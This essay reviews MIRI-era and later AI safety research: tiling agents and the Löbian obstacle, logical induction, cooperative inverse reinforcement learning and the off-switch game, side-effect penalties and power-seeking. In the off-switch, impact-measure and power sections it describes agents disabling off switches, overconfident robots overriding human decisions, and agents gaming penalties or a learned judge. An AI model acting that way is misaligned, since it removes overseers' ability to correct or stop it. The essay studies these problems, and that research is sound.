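Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, suspected as much. He said that current learning algorithms already modified themselves all the time, and he expected a realistic, computationally limited form of probabilistic reasoning to avoid most problems of self-reference. He would have replaced logic as the starting point with supermartingales, random processes whose expected value never rises. If a measure of danger behaves this way, the chance that it ever reaches a catastrophic level stays small. For example, if the measure starts at 0.01, can't go below zero and means catastrophe at 1, that chance is at most 1%. Fallenstein replied that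 this restated the goal without saying how to achieve it, since the AI would still need a reason to believe that its next rewrite wouldn't raise the expected danger. Steinhardt thought the restatement was useful because it suggested rules for action, such as accepting a risk only in return for information that would reduce later risks.

Critics also pointed to program analysis. No algorithm can decide every interesting question about every program, yet engineers routinely prove useful facts about particular ones. An AI could do the same by choosing only successors that are easy to analyse and requiring a safety proof for each change. The tiling work began with this proposal. The difficulty arises when the successor will itself approve successors by checking proofs, not because some safe programs have no safety proof. To trust a descendant a million generations away, whose design it couldn't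 understand, the first AI would need the general principle that what its descendants prove is true. A person who says the AI is safe because it only accepts proven changes is already using this principle, but the AI can't prove it about its own theory.

This reply answers the argument from program analysis, but it doesn't show that AI systems would need such confidence. Fallenstein expected a safe self-improving AI to prove theorems about all its own components, while using other methods to reason about the outside world. That expectation has not held up well. The behaviour of a modern language model comes mostly from billions of trained numbers, and nobody knows how to write "keeps the same goals" as a theorem about them. Developers compare new models with old ones by testing them.

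### From proofs to trust

The main technical papers on the obstacle appeared within about three years: the 2013 draft, Fallenstein and Soares's model in 2014, the report on Vingean reflection in January 2015, and the HOL implementation later that year. The forum page for Yudkowsky's announcement lists 14 posts and comments that link to it. Ten are from 2013 and 2014, and the other four are from 2017, 2020, 2023 and June 2026. The latest is a post on the safety of systems that continue to learn. Links are weak evidence, but these are consistent with people remembering the topic more than they work on it.

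By November 2024, Abram Demski knew of nobody else from the original effort who was still working on tiling. Demski's *seeking collaborators* (2024) advertised an unfunded, part-time project on it. He thought few people worked on tiling partly because many expected powerful AI soon, while tiling results were far from offering practical advice. He had also lost interest in the Löbian approach. He preferred proving properties of the whole system to proving that every single action is safe, and he thought results about probabilities could be strong enough.

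Demski described the subject as the study of when one mind can justifiably trust another. Examples include an AI deciding whether to keep its own safety constraints and people deciding whether to trust an AI. On this view, tiling theorems were meant to identify the conditions for trust, and so rule out designs that would remove their own safeguards if they could, rather than to supply a design. This is a better defence than the chess comparison, because the question of when trust is justified doesn't depend on logic. It also sets a harder standard, since we can conclude little about people and a neural network from a theorem about two idealized agents until someone shows that its conditions hold for them.

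*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. It credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he had not proved that such agents tile. The agents in the paper follow versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts on the policy that looked best before it made any observations. An ordinary agent may want to stop its later self from reacting to new information in ways it now considers harmful. An updateless agent has less reason to interfere, because its later self is still following the original policy.

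The paper assumes that the agent makes no mistake about which future choice will be best. A later research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows an error of up to ε and shows that it carries through to the final result without growing. But the agent might still prefer to modify itself for a gain of up to ε, and to prevent this the error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns. Vingean reflection was also supposed to make it unnecessary to know a smarter successor's best choice, so the new results avoid Löb's theorem but leave much of the original problem unsolved.

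### Cooperation between programs

Löb's theorem has turned out to be more helpful between agents than within one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Let φ be "both cooperate". If φ is provable (written □φ), each program finds a proof and cooperates, so φ is true. Since this reasoning is a proof of □φ → φ, Löb's theorem gives a proof of φ, and both programs cooperate. Neither cooperates with a program that always defects, because no sound theory proves that such a program will cooperate.

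The argument requires unlimited time to search for proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources and applies it to cooperation between them. Demski still expects this kind of reasoning to matter for coordination, though he hopes to replace Löb's theorem with a related result, Payor's lemma.

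### What ended the proof-based work

Nobody refuted the obstacle, which follows from a theorem and would apply to any AI that approved its successors in the way the 2013 draft describes. But the research also relied on the assumption that self-improving AI would need something like formal proof to preserve its goals, and AI then developed along other lines. Sinick's forecast of specialized modules wasn't right either, but his advice to wait for a clearer picture of the design looks better in hindsight than relying on that assumption.

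The shortage of people is harder to separate from this change, particularly as MIRI later closed its research team. But Demski kept working on the problem and still dropped the Löbian approach, because he thought another formalism suited it better. This is the best evidence that staffing wasn't the only cause, and it makes "overtaken" the most accurate description of the proof-based work. A lack of people better explains the slow progress on the wider question of trust, which doesn't depend on how an AI reasons and which the 2025 results answer only for idealized agents.

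## Logical induction

An agent that judges its successor by probabilities instead of proofs still has to predict what the successor's code will do. This is a mathematical question, and standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for reasoning under this uncertainty and an algorithm that meets it. All five researchers worked at MIRI.

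### Uncertainty about mathematical facts

Probability theory works well for uncertainty about how a coin landed, which can only be settled by looking, but it rules out uncertainty about the 87,653rd digit of π, which can be calculated. By one of its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because in logic anything implies a true mathematical statement. A perfectly consistent reasoner would therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

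A common defence of the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker can do this to anyone by knowing one theorem they don't. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore weakened the requirement. A reasoner may lose some money to better-informed opponents, but no opponent with limited computing time should be able to win an unlimited amount.

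### Prices that no trader can exploit

"Logical Induction" models a reasoner as a market. Every sentence φ in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, has a share worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the market sets a price for every sentence and has to buy or sell at that price. A price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven sentences.

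A trader is a program that places an order each day, such as "buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ". The time it takes to produce the order for day n can grow no faster than a fixed power of n. Orders may depend on current prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Traders hold shares in many sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. To value these holdings on day n, we consider every "plausible world", meaning every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. Let Hₙ be a trader's cash and shares after day n, and W(Hₙ) their value in world W. The trader *exploits* the market if the set

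$$\{\, W(H_n) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ plausible on day } n \,\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader risks a limited amount and can gain an unlimited amount. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a *logical inductor*.

If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Once the theorem prover had proved the sentence, every share would be worth a dollar in all plausible worlds, and the trader would gain 50 cents a day. Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the theorem prover has proved "φ or ψ", and a share of φ costs 20 cents and a share of ψ costs 30 cents. A trader who buys one of each pays 50 cents for a pair worth at least a dollar, even if neither sentence has a proof.

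### A remote digit of π

Let the nth claim be that the digit of π at position A(n, n) is a 7, where A is the Ackermann function. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, but the function grows so fast that the fourth is too large for anyone to write out. The claims are easy to state but, after the third, hopelessly slow to check.

Suppose that one claim in ten is true and that no trader can find a more informative pattern. If the market kept charging 15 cents a share, a trader could sell one share, wait for the theorem prover to settle the claim, and then sell another. It would receive 15 cents for every 10 it paid out on average, so its profit would grow without limit while its risk stayed small. If the price were 5 cents, it could profit by buying. The price of the nth claim on day n therefore has to approach 10 cents as n grows, long before the theorem prover settles that claim. Each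 claim's price moves to zero or a dollar after the theorem prover settles it.

If a fast program could pick out claims with a 30% chance of being true, a trader could use it to buy those shares at 10 cents, so their price would have to rise to about 30 cents. The one-in-ten result therefore assumes that no efficient method, including one that uses the market's own prices, can predict these digits any better. Garrabrant and colleagues assumed this about π but did not prove it.

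### How the algorithm finds the prices

The algorithm starts from a list of all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. It runs each program up to its limit and treats the output as a trade order. A program that hasn't finished by then makes no trade. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list.

It then caps the traders' budgets. For every whole number b, it makes a version of each trader whose orders shrink whenever they might lose more than b dollars in total. It combines these versions into a "trading firm", in which version b of the kth trader has a weight of 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the firm can lose at most two dollars. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because the other traders' losses could reduce its gains by at most two dollars.

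The last step is to find prices at which the firm can't profit. Let V(φ) be the price of φ, and let T(φ) be the number of shares of φ that the firm would buy at the prices V, with a negative number for a sale. The algorithm considers the rule

$$V(\varphi) \;\to\; \max\big(0,\; \min(1,\; V(\varphi) + T(\varphi))\big)$$

which raises the price of whatever the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell. The orders are continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there are prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At such prices the firm buys only shares that already cost a dollar and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world.

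For example, suppose that at price p one trader buys 0.2 − p shares of φ and another buys 3(0.6 − p). At a price of 0.5, the first sells 0.3 shares and the second buys 0.3, so the firm makes no net trade and the price is stable.

The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices so close to a fixed point that the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. These gains add up to at most a dollar over all time. The firm therefore doesn't exploit the market, which means no efficient trader does either.

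Continuity also protects the market from paradoxical sentences, such as one that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If traders could buy below 50 cents and sell at any other price, no price would be stable. With continuous orders, the price approaches 50 cents as n grows, and no efficient trader can predict which side of 50 cents it will fall on.

### The main theorems

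Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted from a reasoner that is uncertain about logic. They designed their algorithm around only two of these, that a computer can run it and that efficient traders can't exploit it, and proved that ten more follow. Many of the proofs describe a trader who would profit if the property being proved failed.

| Theorem | Meaning | Who would profit if it failed |
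|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The price of every sentence settles down | A trader who repeatedly buys low and sells high |
| Coherence in the limit | The final prices obey the laws of probability, and every theorem costs a dollar | A trader who buys cheap theorems, or trades related sentences whose prices don't add up |
| Timely learning | If a fast program lists only theorems, the price of the nth on day n approaches a dollar | A trader who buys each theorem cheaply and waits for the proof |
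| Calibration | About 80% of the claims priced near 80 cents are true, if that share settles down | A trader who always buys, or always sells, near 80 cents |
| Self-trust | If the market learns that it will later give a claim a probability above p, it gives the claim a probability of at least about p now | A trader who buys now and sells at the later price |

Timely learning doesn't depend on how long the proofs are. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. Anyone can still prove it for a particular input by running the program. The market learns to price such claims near a dollar long before the runs finish. The prices of the three possible outputs also eventually add up to about a dollar, even while nobody knows which is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues compared this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's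 unproved results to start trusting the rest.

A logical inductor can look badly calibrated for long periods. Suppose claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit decides whether a whole block is true. The right probability for each claim is 50%, but after a long block of true claims, most of the claims given 50% so far will have been true. The share of true claims may then swing back and forth forever. The theorem guarantees only that the share keeps returning close to 50%.

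Self-trust is a probabilistic counterpart of the principle behind the Löbian obstacle, that whatever an agent proves is true. Very roughly,

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \;\big|\; P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \;\gtrsim\; p$$

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains why it isn't enough for a reasoner to expect no change in its beliefs on average. A reasoner might give φ a probability of 50% and expect to give it 0% later if it is true and 100% if it is false. Its expected later probability would still be 50%, but it would expect to be wrong every time. The self-trust theorem rules this out. The theorem applies only when the reasoner learns its later probability approximately, because the exact figure would let it outguess its later self on paradoxical sentences like the one above.

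### What the guarantees leave out

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". The algorithm simulates a growing number of traders and searches for prices by brute force. Restricting the traders to faster programs would reduce the running time but weaken the theorems, and the researchers did not determine the exact trade-off.

"Logical Induction" also proves that nobody can compute how long the prices take to become accurate. Suppose we could calculate, for any theorem and any threshold below a dollar, a day after which the theorem's price would stay above the threshold. To find out whether φ is a theorem, we could search for a proof while checking whether φ's price is ever below a threshold after the day calculated for it. We would eventually find one or the other, because the price of a sentence without a proof settles below a dollar. We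 could then decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which is impossible for a theory that can describe arbitrary computations.

Another theorem shows that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting every price to zero on day 23. No finite record of a system's beliefs can therefore show that it violates the criterion, so an experiment on a real AI system can't test whether it is a logical inductor.

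*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources can work out, and doesn't estimate how much computation a particular task needs. Such limits and estimates would matter to a developer who wanted to know whether a system could predict its own monitor's behaviour. The theorems guarantee that certain patterns will eventually show up in the prices, but not that any pattern will stay hidden until a given date.

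### Attempts to build agents on it

A logical inductor doesn't choose actions or decide which questions should get more computing time. The obvious way to build an agent from one is to use the inductor to estimate how good each action would be and then take the best one, but this requires sensible beliefs about actions the agent won't take.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a box containing 5 dollars and one containing 10. It initially believes the second box is empty, so it always takes the first. A trader who knows better can buy shares in "the agent takes the second box and gets 10 dollars", but these shares never pay, because the agent never takes the second box. The criterion doesn't require the market to correct the mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that they had no guarantee for questions about what would follow if something false were true, and that such questions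 might be central to designing good decision-making algorithms.

The theorems are also difficult to apply to tiling because they are about errors that shrink to zero over time, and in many models the stakes shrink too. If an agent's utility depends continuously on its whole infinite sequence of actions, its choices on very late days hardly matter. The expected gain from modifying itself then approaches zero whether or not the agent trusts its later self, so a theorem showing only that this gain approaches zero would be trivial. To prove something useful, a theorist has to rescale the utility so that late choices still matter.

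The 2025 tiling results by Demski and colleagues avoid these problems by assuming logical omniscience, which logical induction was supposed to make unnecessary. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces this assumption with a condition on an inductor, but the remaining error disappears only on average over the long run.

Demski is still working on the combination. *Abram Demski*, a profile on the website of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes a project that models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, in order to study when one should trust the other. In a project description for MATS, Demski writes that if the research goes well, it would produce advice for AI engineering, such as work on language models. This is a plausible use of the self-trust theorem, but trusting a different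 reasoner is harder than trusting a later version of oneself.

### Later theory: the theorem or the idea?

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld and Demski, 2023) deals with decisions directly. Its agent faces a long series of decision problems, such as betting on digits of π or playing games against other agents. Each hypothesis recommends actions and predicts the rewards for taking them. A rational agent in this sense tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose recommended actions yield the high rewards predicted. In the example of the two boxes, the agent would have to test the hypothesis that predicts 10 dollars and would find it correct.

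This criterion for choosing actions clearly resembles logical induction, with hypotheses in place of traders and kept promises in place of profits. But it is a new criterion, not an application of the 2016 theorem, so only the idea carries over. It also has a limitation, because an agent can safely test a hypothesis repeatedly only if no single test could do irreversible harm.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, took a different approach to mathematical uncertainty. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked for a "heuristic estimator", a procedure that estimates a quantity from arguments that fall short of proof. It should treat two quantities as independent unless an argument shows otherwise. They listed other properties it should have and reported that no existing candidate had them all.

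A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), acknowledges that heuristic estimators resemble logical inductors but distinguishes between them. A logical inductor gives more weight to methods that have predicted well, whereas a heuristic estimator is supposed to work from the arguments themselves. An inductor would give a remote digit of π a 10% chance of being a 7 because about a tenth of earlier digits were. A heuristic estimator would get the same figure by presuming all ten digits are equally likely until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. The Center's work therefore uses neither the theorem nor its main idea, though it addresses a similar problem.

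Two papers from 2026 show continued interest in the problem. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* looks for a computable probability function over the sentences of arithmetic and concludes that nobody has yet found one that follows their logical structure naturally. A logical inductor avoids this problem because only its daily prices have to be computable, not the limit they approach. The paper suggests trying probabilities over "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may contradict each other. The plausible worlds in the 2016 theory can also contain contradictions, because a contradiction may take years to find. *Math for AI safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

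### Language models that prove theorems

The 2016 paper suggested picturing the theorem prover as a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database. That picture is now much closer to reality, and language models supply some of the proofs. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, each stated in the proof-checking language Lean. With a few basic tools and a budget of $50 per attempt, the models settled 147.

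The benchmark counts proofs and refutations, so the models didn't have to give probabilities, and there was no market of traders. Researchers could ask a model how likely each conjecture was to be true and check the answers once the conjectures were proved or refuted. This would be a useful test of calibration, but it couldn't confirm or refute the theory, which allows any number of early mistakes. For now, logical induction and language models that do mathematics are connected only in that both deal with unproved statements.

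### Did it succeed?

Logical induction has a strong claim to success as conceptual clarification, which fits MIRI's stated aim of reducing confusion rather than building products. Before 2016, researchers had long lists of properties that a reasoner under logical uncertainty should have, but they knew of no computable method that combined as many of them as logical induction does. Garrabrant and colleagues derived most of these properties from one requirement and proved that an algorithm can meet it. They explained that the method works because a trader can correct an inconsistency between two prices without knowing what either sentence means, so many narrow pieces of knowledge can add up to good beliefs about all of arithmetic. The main theorems have not needed substantive correction.

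The researchers also hoped that logical induction would lead to useful algorithms. They compared it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can carry out but whose basic approach, rewarding accurate predictors and penalizing complicated ones, became common in machine learning. They hoped, too, that AI scientists could get new guarantees for practical systems by relating them to logical induction. Ten years later, the work that most clearly builds on it is theoretical. Logical induction helped persuade a funder to support MIRI, but there is no sign that it has changed how any developer trains, tests or monitors an AI system.

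The lack of applications weakens the hope that the theorems would make AI safer, though it doesn't cast doubt on the theorems themselves. A developer can't use a guarantee that may take any length of time to apply. A faster algorithm wouldn't be enough to fix this, because the theory would also have to specify what a system with a given amount of computation can and can't predict by a given date.

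## Assistance games and impact measures

Assistance games and impact measures are much easier to test than logical induction, because no experiment can show whether an AI system is a logical inductor. Researchers published work on both in mainstream venues and built systems that behaved as intended in simulations, but neither became a standard part of training.

### A goal that only one player knows

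In an assistance game, a person and a machine pursue the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, defines the game formally and is the source of the name CIRL on the forum's list of abandoned ideas. Both players receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world, the person's action, the machine's action and a parameter θ that describes the person's goal. The machine starts with a prior probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities by watching the person.

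The machine therefore can't assume a fixed reward function, and the person has a reason to teach it. The game reduces to a decision problem for a single agent that can't observe θ, but its number of actions grows exponentially with the number of possible goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) removed this exponential factor and the need to assume that the person is perfectly rational. In the paper's solutions to larger games, the simulated person chose actions that taught the machine, and the machine interpreted them as teaching.

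### The off-switch game

The off-switch theorem described at the start assumed that a system learns nothing from a person's wish to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) dropped that assumption. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person, and it tries to maximize U without knowing U's value. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

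Suppose U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once yields 0.2 on average. A person who never makes mistakes allows the action only when it is worth +1, so waiting yields 0.6. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate e, waiting yields

$$0.6(1-e) - 0.4e = 0.6 - e$$

Waiting is then better than acting only if the person's error rate, e, is below 0.4. The robot would be wrong 40% of the time if it acted alone, so with these payoffs it defers exactly when the person would err less often than it would.

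For a rational person, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the robot's other options. Its advantage over the better of them is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\Pr(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0],\;\; \Pr(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\big\}$$

which is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. In the example it is the smaller of 0.6 and 0.4. The advantage exists because the person's decision carries information about U. A person who flipped a coin would provide none, and waiting would yield only 0.1.

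The original analysis of human error assumed normally distributed beliefs and a particular pattern of mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and proves that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

### A robot that is too sure

The robot has less incentive to defer as it learns. Once it is 99% sure the action is good, acting yields 0.98 and waiting yields 0.99 − e, where e is the chance that the person is wrong. It therefore defers only to people who are wrong less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted this consequence. They gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

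If the robot's confidence is justified, ignoring a less reliable person gives better results. If its prior is wrong, ignoring the person can give worse results. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that an action is good, but such actions are good only 60% of the time, and people err 5% of the time. The robot expects 0.98 from acting and 0.94 from waiting, so it acts. It actually gets 0.2 on average, when waiting would have given it 0.55.

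More observation may not correct the mistake. If the person's real goal isn't among the values of θ the designers allowed for, the robot can only become more confident in a wrong one. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) credits Ryan Carey with showing in 2018 that the approach depends on a correct description of possible human goals.

One reply is that people know things about the world that a robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that even a robot that knows someone's preferences perfectly might choose an action the person knows to be disastrous. The robot would still have a reason to ask, as long as it realizes it may lack such information. Another reply is that people's wishes change, so a robot in a long relationship with someone never finishes learning. Both replies apply to a robot that has learned a lot, but they don't help one whose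 prior excludes the truth.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, modelled people with limited rationality and again found that a system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about their utility. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the problem to many steps and includes the off-switch game as a special case. In its model, the incentive to accept oversight comes from the rewards the system has learned rather than from built-in uncertainty about what people want. The result therefore doesn't depend on a prior, but it depends more on how the rewards are designed.

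### An assistant in Minecraft

For years, researchers tried assistance games only on very small problems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) lists six such studies, each with around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Only one of the six is from after 2020. The paper gives two reasons why the method remained little studied. Planning under uncertainty about the goal seemed computationally intractable, and training requires a model of how people respond to the assistant, which RLHF doesn't need.

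They tackled both problems with a building game based on Minecraft. A person sees the plan of a house and starts to build it, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. The grid has 1,100 positions and ten types of block, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the grid and lose a point for each incorrect one.

PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, failed at this. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the goal and the person's next move, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan.

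To model the person, the researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions. Models that only maximized reward built much faster than people and predicted human actions poorly. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation of the recordings with search. They then compared assistants on houses that had not appeared in training.

| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
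|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict a builder's actions | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained by AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. When someone broke a block it had placed wrongly, it removed similar ones.

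This is good evidence that assistance games can work with far more goals than before. It is weaker evidence against RLHF, because the researchers didn't run a full comparison with it. They thought RLHF would be hard to apply to single moves in a building game. The experiment measured helpfulness and gave the assistant no off switch, so it didn't test whether the assistant would disable one.

Laidlaw and colleagues outlined how to train language models in the same way. One model would play a user whose task the assistant doesn't know at first, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, and fooling the user wouldn't help it. But the judge's verdict would be a proxy reward, so the assistant could learn to exploit the judge instead. For programming tasks, they suggested making the goal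 to pass hidden tests, which removes the need for a learned judge.

### The cost of optimal assistance

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee for repeated assistance games. In each round, the person sees a new goal and acts, and the assistant sees only the action before it responds. The person's action therefore both earns reward directly and signals the goal.

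The difficulty is the number of joint strategies. With ten possible goals and ten actions for each player, there are 10¹⁰ ways for the person to turn goals into actions and 10¹⁰ ways for the assistant to respond, for 10²⁰ combinations. The algorithms avoid searching through them all and still achieve at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward of the best fixed combination, apart from a shortfall per round that shrinks to zero over many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

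The shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the two players agree on a code in advance, 100 times as many rounds are enough. The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, a serious limitation because real users won't. It also assumes that the sequence of goals doesn't depend on what the assistant does, so it doesn't cover an assistant that changes what its user wants.

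Assistance games had a modest revival in papers from 2025 and 2026. AssistanceZero and the new algorithms come from Berkeley, where the 2016 work began, but Benavoli and colleagues work elsewhere. Using assistance games to train language models is still a proposal.

### Penalties for side effects

Assistance games try to learn what people want. An impact measure tries to limit the damage from not knowing. A robot that knocks over a vase on its way across a room has ignored something its reward left out, and designers can't list every such thing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtracted a general penalty from the reward:

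$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty should be large enough to make the robot walk around the vase, but small enough to let it break eggs when someone asks for an omelette.

A simple choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But an agent that has broken one vase can't get back anyway, so breaking a hundred costs it nothing more. Relative reachability instead measures how many other states have become harder to reach:

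$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s} \max\big(\mathrm{Reach}(s'_t; s) - \mathrm{Reach}(s_t; s),\; 0\big)$$

Reach(x; s) is 1 if the agent is already in state s, and it falls towards zero the longer the agent takes to get from x to s.

Choosing the baseline turned out to be just as difficult. Krakovna and colleagues used small grid worlds to show how obvious choices go wrong.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | How this can go wrong |
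|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the beginning | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | A car on a winding road would crash if its driver did nothing, so an agent at the wheel pays no penalty for spilling coffee inside |

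Stepwise inaction avoids the problems with the sushi and the vase, but it needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, for example, the vase breaks only later, so the agent has to simulate what would happen next with and without its action.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli generalized the penalty from reaching states to achieving goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N, which need not include the one people actually care about. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect under R_i after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

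$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals and could earn 10 on each if it does nothing now. Breaking a machine would reduce these amounts to 4 and 9, a total loss of 7 out of 20, so the penalty would be 0.35λ. Walking past the machine might reduce only one amount, to 9.8, for a penalty of 0.01λ.

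The penalty applies to gains as well as losses so that it covers disabling the off switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch *increases* what the agent can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

In five grid worlds, AUP with simulated future effects achieved the best possible outcome every time. It completed the task without side effects in four of them. In the fifth, the best outcome was to leave the off switch alone, even though the agent then shut down before reaching its goal. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed two of the tests because it disabled the off switch and put the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass both tests if it used their baseline and also penalized gains. More surprisingly, AUP needed only five auxiliary rewards, and they could be random, apparently because breaking something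 interferes with so many goals that even arbitrary ones are affected.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns, but its reward did not depend on the fragile green cells it could destroy on the way. AUP used only one auxiliary reward, which came from a network trained to compress random views of the game into a single number. The table compares AUP with PPO trained without a penalty.

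| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Building, in a simple world | Higher | 28% of PPO's |
| Building, with more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building, with cells appearing at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |
| Removing patterns | About the same | About 75% |

AUP reduced side effects on every task, though a cruder penalty for any change from the starting state protected the green cells better on two of them. When cells appeared at random, agents trained with the cruder penalty usually earned no reward. AUP's results also depended on λ, and the agent stopped moving when the researchers raised it far enough.

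### From impact to power

How well an agent could do at many different goals is also a natural measure of its power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined the power of a state s as

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

where V* is the most reward an agent can collect from s onwards under R, γ is the discount on later rewards, and the average is over possible reward functions. Suppose every state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good can only stay there, so its power is 1/2, the average reward. If the agent can instead choose any of nine states and stay in it, its power is 9/10, the average of the highest of nine random rewards.

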